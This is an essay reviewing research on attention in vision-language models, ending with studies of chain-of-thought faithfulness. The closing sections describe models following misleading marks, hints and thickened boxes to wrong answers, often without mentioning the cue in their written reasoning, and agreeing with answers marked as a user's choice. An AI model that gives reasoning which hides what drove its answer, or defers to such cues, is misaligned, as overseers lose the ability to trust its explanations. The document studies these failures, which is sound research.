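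None of the 12 sets did significantly better on this test than random sets of heads from the same layers. The heads found with Gandikota and Bau's method scored −0.003 when the search used comics, compared with an average of −0.039 for the random sets, and 0.159 when it used photographs, compared with 0.092. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Gandikota and Bau had compared their heads with a single random set, which could have scored almost anywhere in a similar range.

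This doesn't overturn the 83.1% figure, because the tasks are different. Kadir and Sonntag measured the probability of a letter on a grid of unrelated photographs, while Gandikota and Bau had a judge match free text to a panel. But the claim that only these particular heads can steer the answer is less well supported, and would need a comparison with many random sets of heads on the comic task itself. Kadir and Sonntag also used the same very strong intervention throughout. A small trial with a weaker one suggested that some of the sets then stand out from random heads.

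The masking test measures whether the model needs a set of heads. The researchers stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the fall when the photograph was irrelevant to the question. The heads found with Gandikota and Bau's method scored about zero. Heads that attended from the question's words to a named object scored 0.116 and 0.126 for the two sets of images, well above all 250 random sets of heads. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image scored −0.002, so the model didn't need them on this test. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a head's attention to the image doesn't predict its contribution to the answer.

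Masking the best of these sets only at the question and the answer options reduced the probability by 0.140, while masking it only at the last token had no effect. Kim and colleagues found roughly the reverse in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models and tasks differ, but either result means that a study of drawn boxes can miss the effect if it measures attention from only one position. The coloured-box comparison measured attention only from the answer position.

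How important a head appears also depends on how researchers disable it. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, removing the 20 top-ranked heads from the first third of the layers cut accuracy by 20 to 30 points on three benchmarks, while removing 20 random heads from those layers cut it by no more than 4. Kim and colleagues found that early heads in LLaVA models attend heavily to the image but aren't important for naming an object. They replaced only the image information that each head reads and left its handling of text intact. Removing a whole head disables its handling of both image and text, so the 20-to-30-point drop may have little to do with vision.

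Single attention heads are rarely decisive. When Kim and colleagues disabled the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases, probably because other heads compensate. So they had to disable many random combinations of heads and estimate each head's contribution by regression. A box could therefore shift the attention of one prominent head without changing the answer.

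### Evidence that the model has but doesn't use

Attending to the right region may also not be enough for a correct answer. A model can say that a red traffic light is green either because it doesn't represent the light as red, or because it represents the colour but doesn't use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how often each failure happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. They also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the model's internal vectors whether the object and its correct attribute were represented.

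The probe found the evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated cautious lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. To do this, they added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing, as a stand-in for how it behaves when the evidence is missing. The bounds depend on that stand-in being a fair one, and the study covers only simple attributes, but both models clearly often fail to use evidence they have.

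Veikherman and colleagues then increased attention from every text token to the object's region, in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. More attention to the right region therefore helps, but about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, even though human annotators had supplied the region.

Attention was also much better at showing where an object was than at showing what the model represented about it. As one baseline, Veikherman and colleagues built a probe from attention weights adjusted for region size, much like relative region attention. It scored 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen at separating the object's region from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.67 to 0.83 at judging whether a candidate colour, material or shape was correct. Their main probe, which reads the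 vectors themselves, scored 0.87 to 0.97 on the same task when they trained it separately for each attribute value.

*LOCUS* shows that a model's accuracy can rise while its attention to the relevant object falls. Tao and colleagues trained a second version of the model with written descriptions of the target instead of crops. Its accuracy on V-Star rose from 79.6% to 83.8%, but it put a smaller share of its attention on the relevant object than the untrained model did. The version trained with crops improved on both measures, reaching 87.4% accuracy, but it still sometimes attended to the right object and misread it. For example, it gave a single colour for a multicoloured Apple logo.

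Attention still partly predicts whether an answer will be right. *Reaching Is Not Finding* paired successful attempts with failed ones. The successful attempt had more attention on the target in 81% of pairs for the fine-tuned model and 68% for the other. This correlation could arise because attention helps the model find the target, or because an easily recognised target both attracts attention and is easy to locate.

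A drawn box changes the image tokens, whereas Veikherman and colleagues changed how the text tokens attended to an unchanged image. In the two models they studied, as in most current ones, the image tokens come before the question and can't be influenced by it, so a box changes them in the same way whatever the question is. Veikherman and colleagues mention a drawn box as one way to make an object stand out, but in their experiments they blurred the object's surroundings instead. For LLaVA, blurring reduced the error rate only from 39.2% to 36.6%.

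## What happens to visual attention during a chain of thought, and do boxes hold it in place?

Most of the attention measurements described so far come from a single point in the model's output, often just before the answer. A chain of thought has hundreds of such points, and the model may attend to a different part of the image at each one. Several studies report that attention to the image weakens or spreads out when models reason. A box might help by keeping attention on the region that matters, but that claim needs its own evidence.

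### Does reasoning weaken the focus on the relevant region?

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, tested seven models on 1,450 questions from TextVQA, which asks about written words in photographs. One kind of prompt asked for the answer directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third, region-guided kind directed the model to the relevant part of the image. They used ground-truth boxes for the relevant regions to calculate relative region attention for each head, then averaged it within each layer.

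Relative region attention was lowest with the reasoning prompt, higher with the direct prompt and highest with the region-guided prompt. Direct answers were also more accurate than reasoned ones, and region guidance improved accuracy.

However, the researchers measured attention from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore shows how asking for reasoning affects attention, not how the reasoning itself affects it. Attention may well drift away from the relevant region over many steps, which is Peng and colleagues' explanation, but this measurement can't show it.

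They also found that relative region attention was higher for questions the models answered correctly than for those they got wrong. This could be only because small or blurred text is hard both to attend to and to read. To test whether attention affects the answer, they built a method that uses the model's own attention to pick out the relevant image tokens, then increases the weight on them while the model writes. Across four models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, typically by about one point. The largest gain was from 66.7% to 74.0%, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, a test of visual hallucination. On the same test, Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 69.2% to 68.1%. More focus seems to help a little, although the method can pick the wrong region, and more accurate selection might help more.

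Reasoning makes models worse at some visual tasks and better at others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones on 12 kinds of task. Reasoning lowered average performance by 4.6% on locating objects, 4.8% on counting and 3.3% on questions that need outside knowledge. It raised performance by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images. TextVQA mostly tests whether a model can find and read something, so we would expect reasoning to lower performance on it.

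Jin and colleagues also cut each chain of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model questioned its reading of the image and where it questioned its own reasoning. Doubts about the image became steadily rarer as the chain went on, while doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle. These are counts of what the model wrote, and a model can write that it is checking the image without attending to it any more than before. When the researchers hid crucial parts of the images behind mosaics, the models expressed more doubts of both kinds but often still answered when they should have declined.

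Jin and colleagues report that in long chains of thought, attention also moves from the image tokens to the reasoning the model has already written. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) describes a similar shift in a case study of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one science question, where attention moved from the image to an intermediate step that carried visual information.

Some of this decline happens simply because the reasoning adds tokens. Suppose a model gives every token the same weight and starts with 256 image tokens and a 50-token question. The image gets 84% of the attention at first, but only 32% once the model has written 500 tokens of reasoning. Relative region attention doesn't change in this example, because it compares a region only with the rest of the image. A falling share for the whole image therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost its focus on the relevant part.

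### When does the model still need the image?

Less attention to the image would do little harm if the model had already extracted the information it needed. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They blocked attention to the image tokens, either from a chosen layer upwards or after the model had written a chosen number of tokens, and measured how much accuracy fell. The model kept everything it had computed before the block.

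In one task, the model counted objects of a given colour in a computer-generated scene. When it answered without reasoning, blocking its attention to the image during the answer didn't affect accuracy, as long as it could attend to the image while processing the question. When it reasoned first, blocking the image from the start lowered accuracy. Blocking it after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as large a drop, and blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. On TallyQA, a counting test with real photographs, blocking the image after 32 tokens already had little effect. Blocking caused no loss when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction alone didn't cause the drop.

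The content of the model's text seems to matter more than its length. When Osaka and colleagues supplied the colours of all the objects as text, blocking the image no longer lowered accuracy on the counting task. It still did when the text left out the colours.

They then tested what happens when the model writes the colours itself. The model first says which quarter of a scene contains a certain object, such as the only yellow star, and then has to count the green objects in that quarter. The researchers blocked the image at a point chosen separately for each response. Accuracy fell when they blocked it just before the model wrote the first relevant colour, but blocking it after the model had written the colours it needed had no measurable effect overall.

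At the same two points, they also swapped the stored image information for that of a nearly identical scene in which some objects had different colours, which changed the correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count only when the swap came before the model had written the colours.

The model also keeps useful visual information outside the written text. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of a normal response and replayed them in two conditions, one where the model had access to the image while processing the question and one where it didn't. Blocking the image for the rest of the response lowered accuracy by 6 points (from 87% to 81%) with that earlier access and by 14 points (from 80% to 66%) without it. The replayed text was the same in both conditions, so the smaller drop must come from visual information the model kept from processing the question.

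The before-and-after results come only from Qwen2.5-VL-32B on generated scenes without markings. If the pattern carries over, a box should matter most while the model processes the question and writes its first description of the image. It wouldn't have to hold attention in place for the whole chain of thought. A box that led to a wrong early description could also affect the answer long after the model had stopped attending to the box.

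### Training attention to match the reasoning

If a model attends to the objects it writes about, the text may determine where it attends, or the model may be writing about whatever it already attends to. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) trained a model to make its text and attention agree, then checked which had changed.

Their method, Self-Saliency, rewards Qwen3-VL-8B for attending to what its reasoning mentions. Software splits each chain of thought into steps and keeps those that describe the image. A separate object-finding model then locates the things that each step mentions. The attention score for a step is

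$$\phi = \frac{\text{average attention on the patches in the named regions}}{\text{highest attention on any patch in the image}}$$

As an invented example, if the patches in the named regions average 0.004 and the strongest patch anywhere has 0.020, the step scores 0.2. The training also rewards correct answers and the right format. Nobody draws the regions on the image, and the trained model works without the object finder.

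The original model averaged 61.1 over 25 benchmarks. The same training without the attention reward raised the average to 63.5, and Self-Saliency, which includes the reward, reached 64.3, so the reward added only 0.8 points. It improved 16 of the 25 results and lowered nine. On V-Star, which tests small details in photographs, the reward raised the score from 79.6 to 82.7, still below the original model's 84.3.

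Rewarding attention helped only when the rewarded regions followed the model's own reasoning. Rewarding attention to objects named in the question gave an average of 63.3, and rewarding attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre gave 63.4, so neither did better than training with no attention reward. A box drawn before the model starts to reason is more like the question-based version, because it can't adapt to what the model writes. But a training target is very different from a line on the image, so the comparison is only suggestive.

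Self-Saliency mainly changed what the model wrote. Its chains of thought became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. To separate changes in attention from changes in the text, Berger and colleagues fed the same 200 chains of thought to the model before and after training. The two attention heads used for the reward put 46.2% of their image attention on the named regions both times. The average over all heads in that layer rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, a small but statistically significant increase. A chain of thought that mentions the regions with the most attention is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning guides the attention.

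This kind of training also has to overcome models' general tendency to attend to the edges of the image. Berger and colleagues measured attention in four models on 1,800 image-question pairs. The table gives relative region attention for different parts of the image. The last row shows, on the same scale, how often human annotators' boxes for the relevant regions covered each part.

| | Outermost ring of patches | Everything inside it | Highest single patch |
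|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (top left) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (bottom left) |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (top right) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (top right) |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

All four models gave the border more attention than average, though the relevant objects rarely appeared there, and the patch with the most attention was always in a corner. This fits the finding in *Bits, Not Boxes* that zooming in on the area with the most attention nearly always selected a corner. A box drawn near the edge may therefore surround a region that already had high attention. After training with Self-Saliency, the two rewarded heads attended less to the corners, but most of that attention moved to other parts of the border and a smaller part moved towards the centre.

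### Boxes as part of the reasoning

A chain of thought can use boxes in several ways. In Visual CoT (Shao et al., 2024), the model predicts a box around the region it needs, but the box isn't drawn on the image. Instead, the model receives a crop of that region as a second image and then answers.

*GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out the second image. Its models write box coordinates in the middle of their reasoning and continue without receiving new pixels. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B by reinforcement learning on only 20 questions. They rewarded the models for correct answers and for including at least one correctly formatted box, but not for putting it in the right place.

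Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 49.5% to 72.9% on questions about spatial relations and from 40.8% to 47.8% on counting. Its boxes overlapped only partly with the regions annotators had marked as important. The main results don't include a model trained with the same answer rewards but without boxes, so the boxes may not be responsible for the gains.

Fan and colleagues also tested how the boxes affect attention. The trained model writes its reasoning in two parts, and the boxes usually come in the first. For 100 questions, they deleted the boxes from the first part, had the model write the second part again, and measured its attention to the image over the first 50 tokens. Attention per image token was clearly higher when the boxes were present.

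Text length doesn't explain this result, because deleting the coordinates shortens the text, which should leave slightly more attention for the image. But the trained model usually writes boxes in the first part of its reasoning, so removing them may have disturbed it. The second part could also differ between the two conditions, and attention to the image varies with the words being written.

Fan and colleagues measured attention to the whole image, not to the regions inside the boxes, and one measure can't substitute for the other. In five models, Peng and colleagues found that heads that attend more to the image usually spread that attention more widely, with some exceptions (correlation above 0.9).

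Attention to the image as a whole can still be useful. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on simple games and on finding objects in simulated rooms. The model also improved by up to about 11 points at answering questions about single images from these tasks. Its relative attention per image token rose only slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358, where 1 is the average over all tokens. The researchers reproduced part of the improvement by artificially increasing attention to the image in the model before this training. The written boxes in *GRIT* could help similarly, without directing the model to any particular region.

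An example from Fan and colleagues shows that a model's boxes can disagree with its written reasoning. The model wrote that a photograph of seven zebras showed six, and then listed seven boxes. In the second part of its reasoning, it confirmed that the boxes covered all the zebras.

### Drawing a new box at each step

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CURV*, did put boxes on the image. They trained models to answer questions about charts in a repeating cycle:

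1. The model writes one step of reasoning and predicts the region of the chart that the step relies on.
2. Software marks that region on a copy of the chart.
3. The model receives the marked copy as an extra image and writes the next step.

For example, if the question were which of two bars is taller, the model could get one copy of the image with the first bar marked and then another with the second marked. In the first stage of training, the model learns to find the region that belongs to a given step. In the second, it learns to write the steps and regions together.

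The researchers compared three ways of showing the region: highlighting it with a mask, drawing a box around it and cropping it. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after both stages of training. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers.

| | Single chart, one operation | Single chart, nested operations | Several charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.2% | 28.7% | 19.0% |
| Highlighted region | 69.9% | 40.2% | 26.1% |
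| Drawn box | 63.3% | 35.3% | 23.6% |
| Crop | 62.1% | 32.3% | 20.1% |

Boxes did worse than highlighting in all three columns, but the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with only the second stage of training, did better with boxes than with highlighting on the easiest questions (58.1% against 54.2%). Boxes narrowly beat crops, but this lead is hard to interpret because the crops had a sixteenth of the resolution. Under a stricter rule that accepted only exact answers, crops were slightly ahead of boxes on the easiest questions (60.7% against 59.6%).

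The gains over the untrained model combine several effects, since the model practised on thousands of similar chart questions, learned to reason in steps and received a fresh copy of the chart each time. The copy might help even without a box, because it puts the image back next to the latest reasoning. To isolate the effect of the box, the researchers would need to train another model the same way with unmarked copies, and ideally a third with boxes in the wrong places. Misplaced boxes lowered accuracy in Li and colleagues' two-pass method, but that model also received crops.

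An earlier test in the same paper comes closer to measuring whether visual guidance and reasoning help each other. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o 60 questions about charts from scientific papers. It answered 43.3% correctly with neither aid, 53.3% when it reasoned first, 61.7% when given visual information prepared by human annotators, and 86.7% with both. The visual information added 18 points without reasoning and 33 points with it.

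The difference is striking even for a small sample, but it doesn't show that the guidance worked by directing attention. The researchers found no visual reading errors when GPT-4o had the annotators' information. The guidance could have prevented such errors by helping the model find the right part of the chart, or by giving it facts that it would otherwise have misread.

Guo and colleagues say their method shifts the model's attention across the chart, but they compare highlights, boxes and crops by measuring accuracy. A box could raise accuracy simply by making clear which bar or line the previous step was about.

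The case that drawn boxes guide attention during reasoning thus depends on combining results from different kinds of experiment. *CURV* draws boxes but compares them by accuracy, while the experiments that measure attention use changed prompts, coordinates in the text and training rewards rather than drawn boxes. A drawn box may plausibly make a model attend more to the right region as it reasons, but these experiments don't establish that, and they give even less support to the idea that a box keeps attention there throughout.

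Berger and colleagues' method suggests a direct test. Researchers could give a model the same chain of thought with the clean image and with the boxed one, and compare relative region attention at every step. They could then let the model reason freely with the boxed image and block the extra attention to the region, in one run before the model has described it and in another run after. If the box's advantage disappeared only with the early block, the box would be guiding the model's first description, and later attention to the region would matter little.

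## Do models follow markings that point to the wrong answer, and does their reasoning say so?

If a box can affect how a model first describes an image, a badly chosen box can lead it to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues' random boxes lowered accuracy, but they marked irrelevant places rather than favouring a particular wrong answer. Other researchers have added markings that favour a specific wrong answer, counted how often models choose it, and checked whether the chain of thought mentions the marking. If the chain of thought usually mentions it, people could catch these errors by reading the reasoning.

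### A thicker box around the wrong object

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions from the depth section of CV-Bench, a test of visual perception. Each question asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. The image already has a red box around one object and a blue box around the other, and the question refers to the boxes by colour.

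In one question about which object is closer, a red box surrounds a desk and a blue box surrounds the chair, which is closer. The researchers made two versions of the image, one with a thicker blue box, which favours the right answer, and one with a thicker red box, which favours the wrong one. The photograph, question and options stay the same. If a model answers "chair" to the first version and "desk" to the second, it has followed the thicker box.

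The study tested three kinds of cue, each in the image and in the text:

| Cue | In the image | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | A hint written on the image | A sentence such as "According to me, the answer is (A)" |
| Emphasis | One box thicker than the other | Asterisks around the letter of one option |
| Position | Objects on swapped sides | Options in swapped order |

The accuracy gap measures how much a cue affects a model's answers:

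$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{acc}(D^+) - \text{acc}(D^-)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of questions in which the cue points to the right answer, and $D^-$ is the set in which it points to the wrong one. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of the 100 questions right in both versions, 18 right only when the thick box surrounds the right object, 6 right only when it surrounds the wrong one, and 16 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 78% with the helpful box and 66% with the misleading one, so the accuracy gap is 12 points.

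The articulation rate is calculated only over the 18 questions on which the answer changed in the direction of the cue. It is the share of those questions on which the model wrote in its chain of thought that it relied on the cue. If it did so in 3 of the 18 chains written with the misleading thick box, the rate is 17%. A chain in which the model mentions the box but dismisses it doesn't count.

Some of the 18 answers may have changed for other reasons. Six answers changed in the opposite direction, which is hard to attribute to the cue, so perhaps six of the 18 were also noise. The rate among answers that the box changed would then be 3 out of 12, or 25%. Articulation rates can therefore be too low, especially when the accuracy gap is small. Balasubramanian and colleagues limited this problem by examining the reasoning only where the gap was statistically significant. With 100 pairs, that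 requires a gap of at least 4 points, and usually more.

### What the chains of thought mentioned

The study compared three groups of models. The first was instruction-tuned and included Llama 3.2 Vision and several Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. The second, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, was fine-tuned on written examples of reasoning. The third, QVQ, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

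The models trained by reinforcement learning had smaller accuracy gaps and much higher articulation rates than the other two groups. In those groups, the articulation rate was close to zero regardless of the gap's size, and fine-tuning on examples of reasoning made no clear difference. These comparisons used prompts with 25 worked examples before the question. The researchers excluded many open models from the tests that put image cues in those examples because the models handled multiple images poorly.

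Even the models trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned the image cues. They often wrote that they had relied on a hint in the question or on asterisks around an option, and less often that they had relied on a hint written in the image. They didn't mention box thickness or the side an object was on at any significant rate. The researchers analysed reasoning only for cues with a significant effect, so box thickness must have changed the answers of at least one of these models.

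These models' chains of thought more often mentioned relying on a cue when it favoured the wrong answer. Examples that taught a model to follow a cue, such as 25 questions in which the asterisks always marked the right option, widened the accuracy gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning but didn't increase mentions of the cue.

In some chains of thought, models reasoned correctly and then switched to the other answer. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer, without mentioning the cue. In another, the model wrote that it had been instructed to follow the hint, and did so against its own reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this inconsistent reasoning, and suggest that it could be a warning sign when the chain of thought doesn't mention the cue.

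Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so it isn't just random error. But it was common mainly with textual cues and rarer with visual ones. Inconsistency is therefore least useful as a warning sign when the cue is a thickened box, which the models also rarely mentioned.

### Why would a model leave the box out?

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention only cues that seem like plausible reasons for an answer, such as a hint from the user but not the thickness of a line. They present this as a hypothesis and say they have no theory to explain the difference.

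They also tested it on two sets of photographs with no added markings. In Waterbirds, models decide whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background can match the bird or mislead. In CelebA, they decide whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is more common among the women in the collection than among the men. Habitat is a reasonable clue to the kind of bird, but gender isn't a reasonable clue to hair colour when the hair is visible. Models often cited the background as a reason for their answers, but they almost never cited gender as a reason, although many mentioned it.

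The study plots individual models' accuracy gaps on CV-Bench and gives exact values for these two sets. The table shows ten of the twelve models on Waterbirds, with gaps calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, misleading background | Accuracy, matching background | Gap (points) | Articulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Instruction-tuned | 49% | 97% | 48 | 41% |
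| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction-tuned | 64% | 96% | 32 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction-tuned | 75% | 98% | 23 | 88% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Instruction-tuned | 85% | 98% | 13 | 72% |
| LLaVA-CoT | Fine-tuned on reasoning | 36% | 95% | 59 | 94% |
| VLM-R1 | Fine-tuned on reasoning | 29% | 93% | 64 | 83% |
| QVQ-72B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 96% | 34 | 88% |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 85% | 96% | 11 | 87% |
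| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reinforcement learning | 86% | 97% | 11 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reinforcement learning | 90% | 97% | 7 | 70% |

The same instruction-tuned models that almost never mentioned a cue on CV-Bench often cited the background here. So they can name a cue that affects their answers, but whether they do depends heavily on the kind of cue, which fits the hypothesis.

The CelebA results support this less well, because the gaps were only 2 to 10 points for most models and VLM-R1's was in the opposite direction. The two groups also contain different photographs, so one may be harder than the other. If a model didn't rely on gender, leaving gender out of its reasoning was accurate.

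Two other findings suggest that reasonableness is at most part of the explanation. First, the models mentioned a hint less often when the researchers wrote it on the image than when they put it in the question. Relying on the hint should be about equally reasonable in either case, unless the model assumes that only the text comes from the user.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of images that differ by a single object. In eight open models, the chain of thought sometimes omitted an object whose removal greatly changed the model's prediction, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal hardly changed it. Models therefore also leave out influences that would be reasonable to cite, such as an object in the picture.

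A simpler possibility is that line thickness affects a model's answer even though the model can't describe it. Researchers could test this by asking the same models which of the two boxes has the thicker outline. If a model can't answer correctly but its original answers still follow the thicker box, we shouldn't expect its reasoning to mention thickness.

The articulation rates are also uncertain. With only a hundred questions, a small gap leaves few changed answers to analyse. GPT-4.1 classified the chains of thought and had to judge whether the model would have given the same answer without the cue, which is often impossible to tell from the text alone. The closed models' chains were also incomplete, because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to write out its reasoning as part of its answer. QVQ was the only model in the reinforcement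 learning group whose full reasoning they could read, so the true rates for the others may be higher.

The effect of a marking may also depend on the task. A nearer object usually looks larger, so a thicker outline could act as a cue to depth. The same outline might have less effect on a question about colour.

### Does training a model to reason make it harder to mislead?

The smaller gaps of the models trained by reinforcement learning may not be due to that training, because these models also differ from the others in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were among the strongest models of their time, while the instruction-tuned group included models with as few as 3 billion parameters. On Waterbirds, the instruction-tuned InternVL2.5-78B had nearly as small a gap as o4-mini, and QVQ-72B had a larger gap than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. VLM-R1's grouping is also uncertain, since its developers describe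 it as an "R1-style" model, after a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with the models they came from in a better-controlled way. The researchers added true but irrelevant information to the images in 506 questions from tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The additions left the correct answer unchanged, though some could suggest a plausible wrong one. An image generator made most of the edits, and human experts checked every edited image.

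| Model | Clean image | With irrelevant addition | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than the models they came from. The extra loss probably comes from the content of the additions, which have more chances to affect the answer when the chain of thought is longer. It doesn't reflect a general weakness with altered images, because the reasoning versions did about as well as the original models at coping with blurred or otherwise degraded images on the same questions.

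This is consistent with the CV-Bench results, because an irrelevant addition differs from a cue that favours one option. But it means we can't assume that training a model to reason will protect it from misleading material in an image.

Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mentioned the irrelevant addition in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. They take this as evidence that the additions enter the reasoning and lead to errors. That probably happens in some cases, but GPT-5 already got about 93 questions wrong on the clean images, compared with about 111 with the additions. Many of the errors on the altered images may therefore have had nothing to do with the addition, even where the answer mentioned it. A model may also be more likely to discuss everything in the image when the question is already difficult for it.

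### Marks that endorse an answer

Marking one of the answer options, as if the user had already chosen it, favours an answer more directly than thickening a box does. *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models* (2024), an early example, put multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and social situations into images and marked one option, for example by filling in the bubble beside it and colouring its text.

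On the general-knowledge questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose an option 30 to 45 percentage points more often when that option was marked, and its accuracy fell by up to 23 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed no significant shift, and GPT-4o mini shifted more than LLaVA but less than Gemini. Claude Haiku's results depended heavily on the layout. It shifted by at most 20 points on the general-knowledge questions, but in one layout of the social questions it chose option C every time that option was marked.

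These models are now long out of date, and the marks were highlighted answer options, not boxes around objects. A filled bubble can reasonably look like a user's choice or even an answer key. The experiment shows that models can follow marks in an image, but it didn't test how a box affects a model's perception of what is inside.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on image questions with marks that indicated a wrong answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that an eight-sided polygon was purple when the image had no marks. When marks indicated the option "red", it answered red and wrote as if it had seen that colour, without mentioning the marks.

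The table shows how often four open models followed the marks in computer-generated polygon scenes and in recoloured photographs. It includes only scenes that the model had answered correctly without any cue. The "mentioned" columns show how many of the answers that followed the marks also referred to them in the explanation.

| Model | Polygons: followed | Mentioned | Photographs: followed | Mentioned |
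|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 4 | 19 of 68 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 6 | 0 of 45 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 27 | 12 of 41 | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 8 | 8 of 26 | 1 |

Three of the four models followed the misleading marks in most of the polygon scenes and in just under a third of the photographs. The newer Qwen3.5 was much more resistant than Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 answered 50 of the 100 polygon scenes correctly on the clean images. Over all 100 scenes, including those it got wrong on the clean image, it answered 91 correctly with helpful marks and 4 with misleading ones.

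InternVL3.5 usually mentioned the visual marks in the polygon scenes, but it never mentioned the ones it followed in the photographs. Any explicit reference to a mark counts as a mention, even if the model rejects the mark, so articulation rates would be the same as these mention rates or lower.

A model can also mention a mark and still follow it. Qwen3.5 mentioned the marks in 6 of the 8 polygon answers that followed them and in 26 of the 40 that didn't. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a sentence endorsing the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5 followed the cues in 49 of the 50 scenes, up from 44. The number of wrong answers that mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to 6. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the sentence, 3 only the marks and 5 both, so someone reading the explanations would often learn about the misleading sentence but not the misleading marks.

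A language model classified the explanations in this study too, but the researchers checked its classifications against human labels. They matched the final human label in 54 of 55 judgements about image cues. The samples are still small, particularly for Gemma3.

Asking the model to be more open about the cues didn't reliably help either. In 40 polygon scenes with both kinds of cue, the researchers told Qwen2.5 to give its visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues. It still gave 39 wrong answers, the same number as before, although every wrong answer then mentioned a cue. On 65 photographs, the same instructions raised the share of answers that followed the cues from 83.1% to 95.4%.

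Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested how much the written reasoning affected the final answer. They gave Qwen2.5 50 photographs with misleading marks and text, and had it continue from different openings. It got 3 right when the opening was its original reasoning on the misleading input, 30 when it was the reasoning it had written for the clean image, and 38 when it was only the answer from the clean image. When they edited the clean reasoning so it no longer identified the answer, the model got 1 right. The stated answer therefore seems to matter more than the steps leading to it, although the edited reasoning had also lost much of its visual detail.

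The study tested three recent closed models, listed as gpt-6-luna, claude-haiku-5-5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite, only with misleading marks and text together. In the polygon scenes, they chose the wrong answer the cues pointed to in 12 of 34, 15 of 36 and 20 of 42 cases, respectively. The GPT model mentioned neither cue in half of those answers and the Claude model in 2 of 15, while the Gemini model always mentioned at least one. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, the GPT model followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. Newer models can still follow misleading cues without mentioning them, but these results don't show how much of the effect came from the marks rather than the text.

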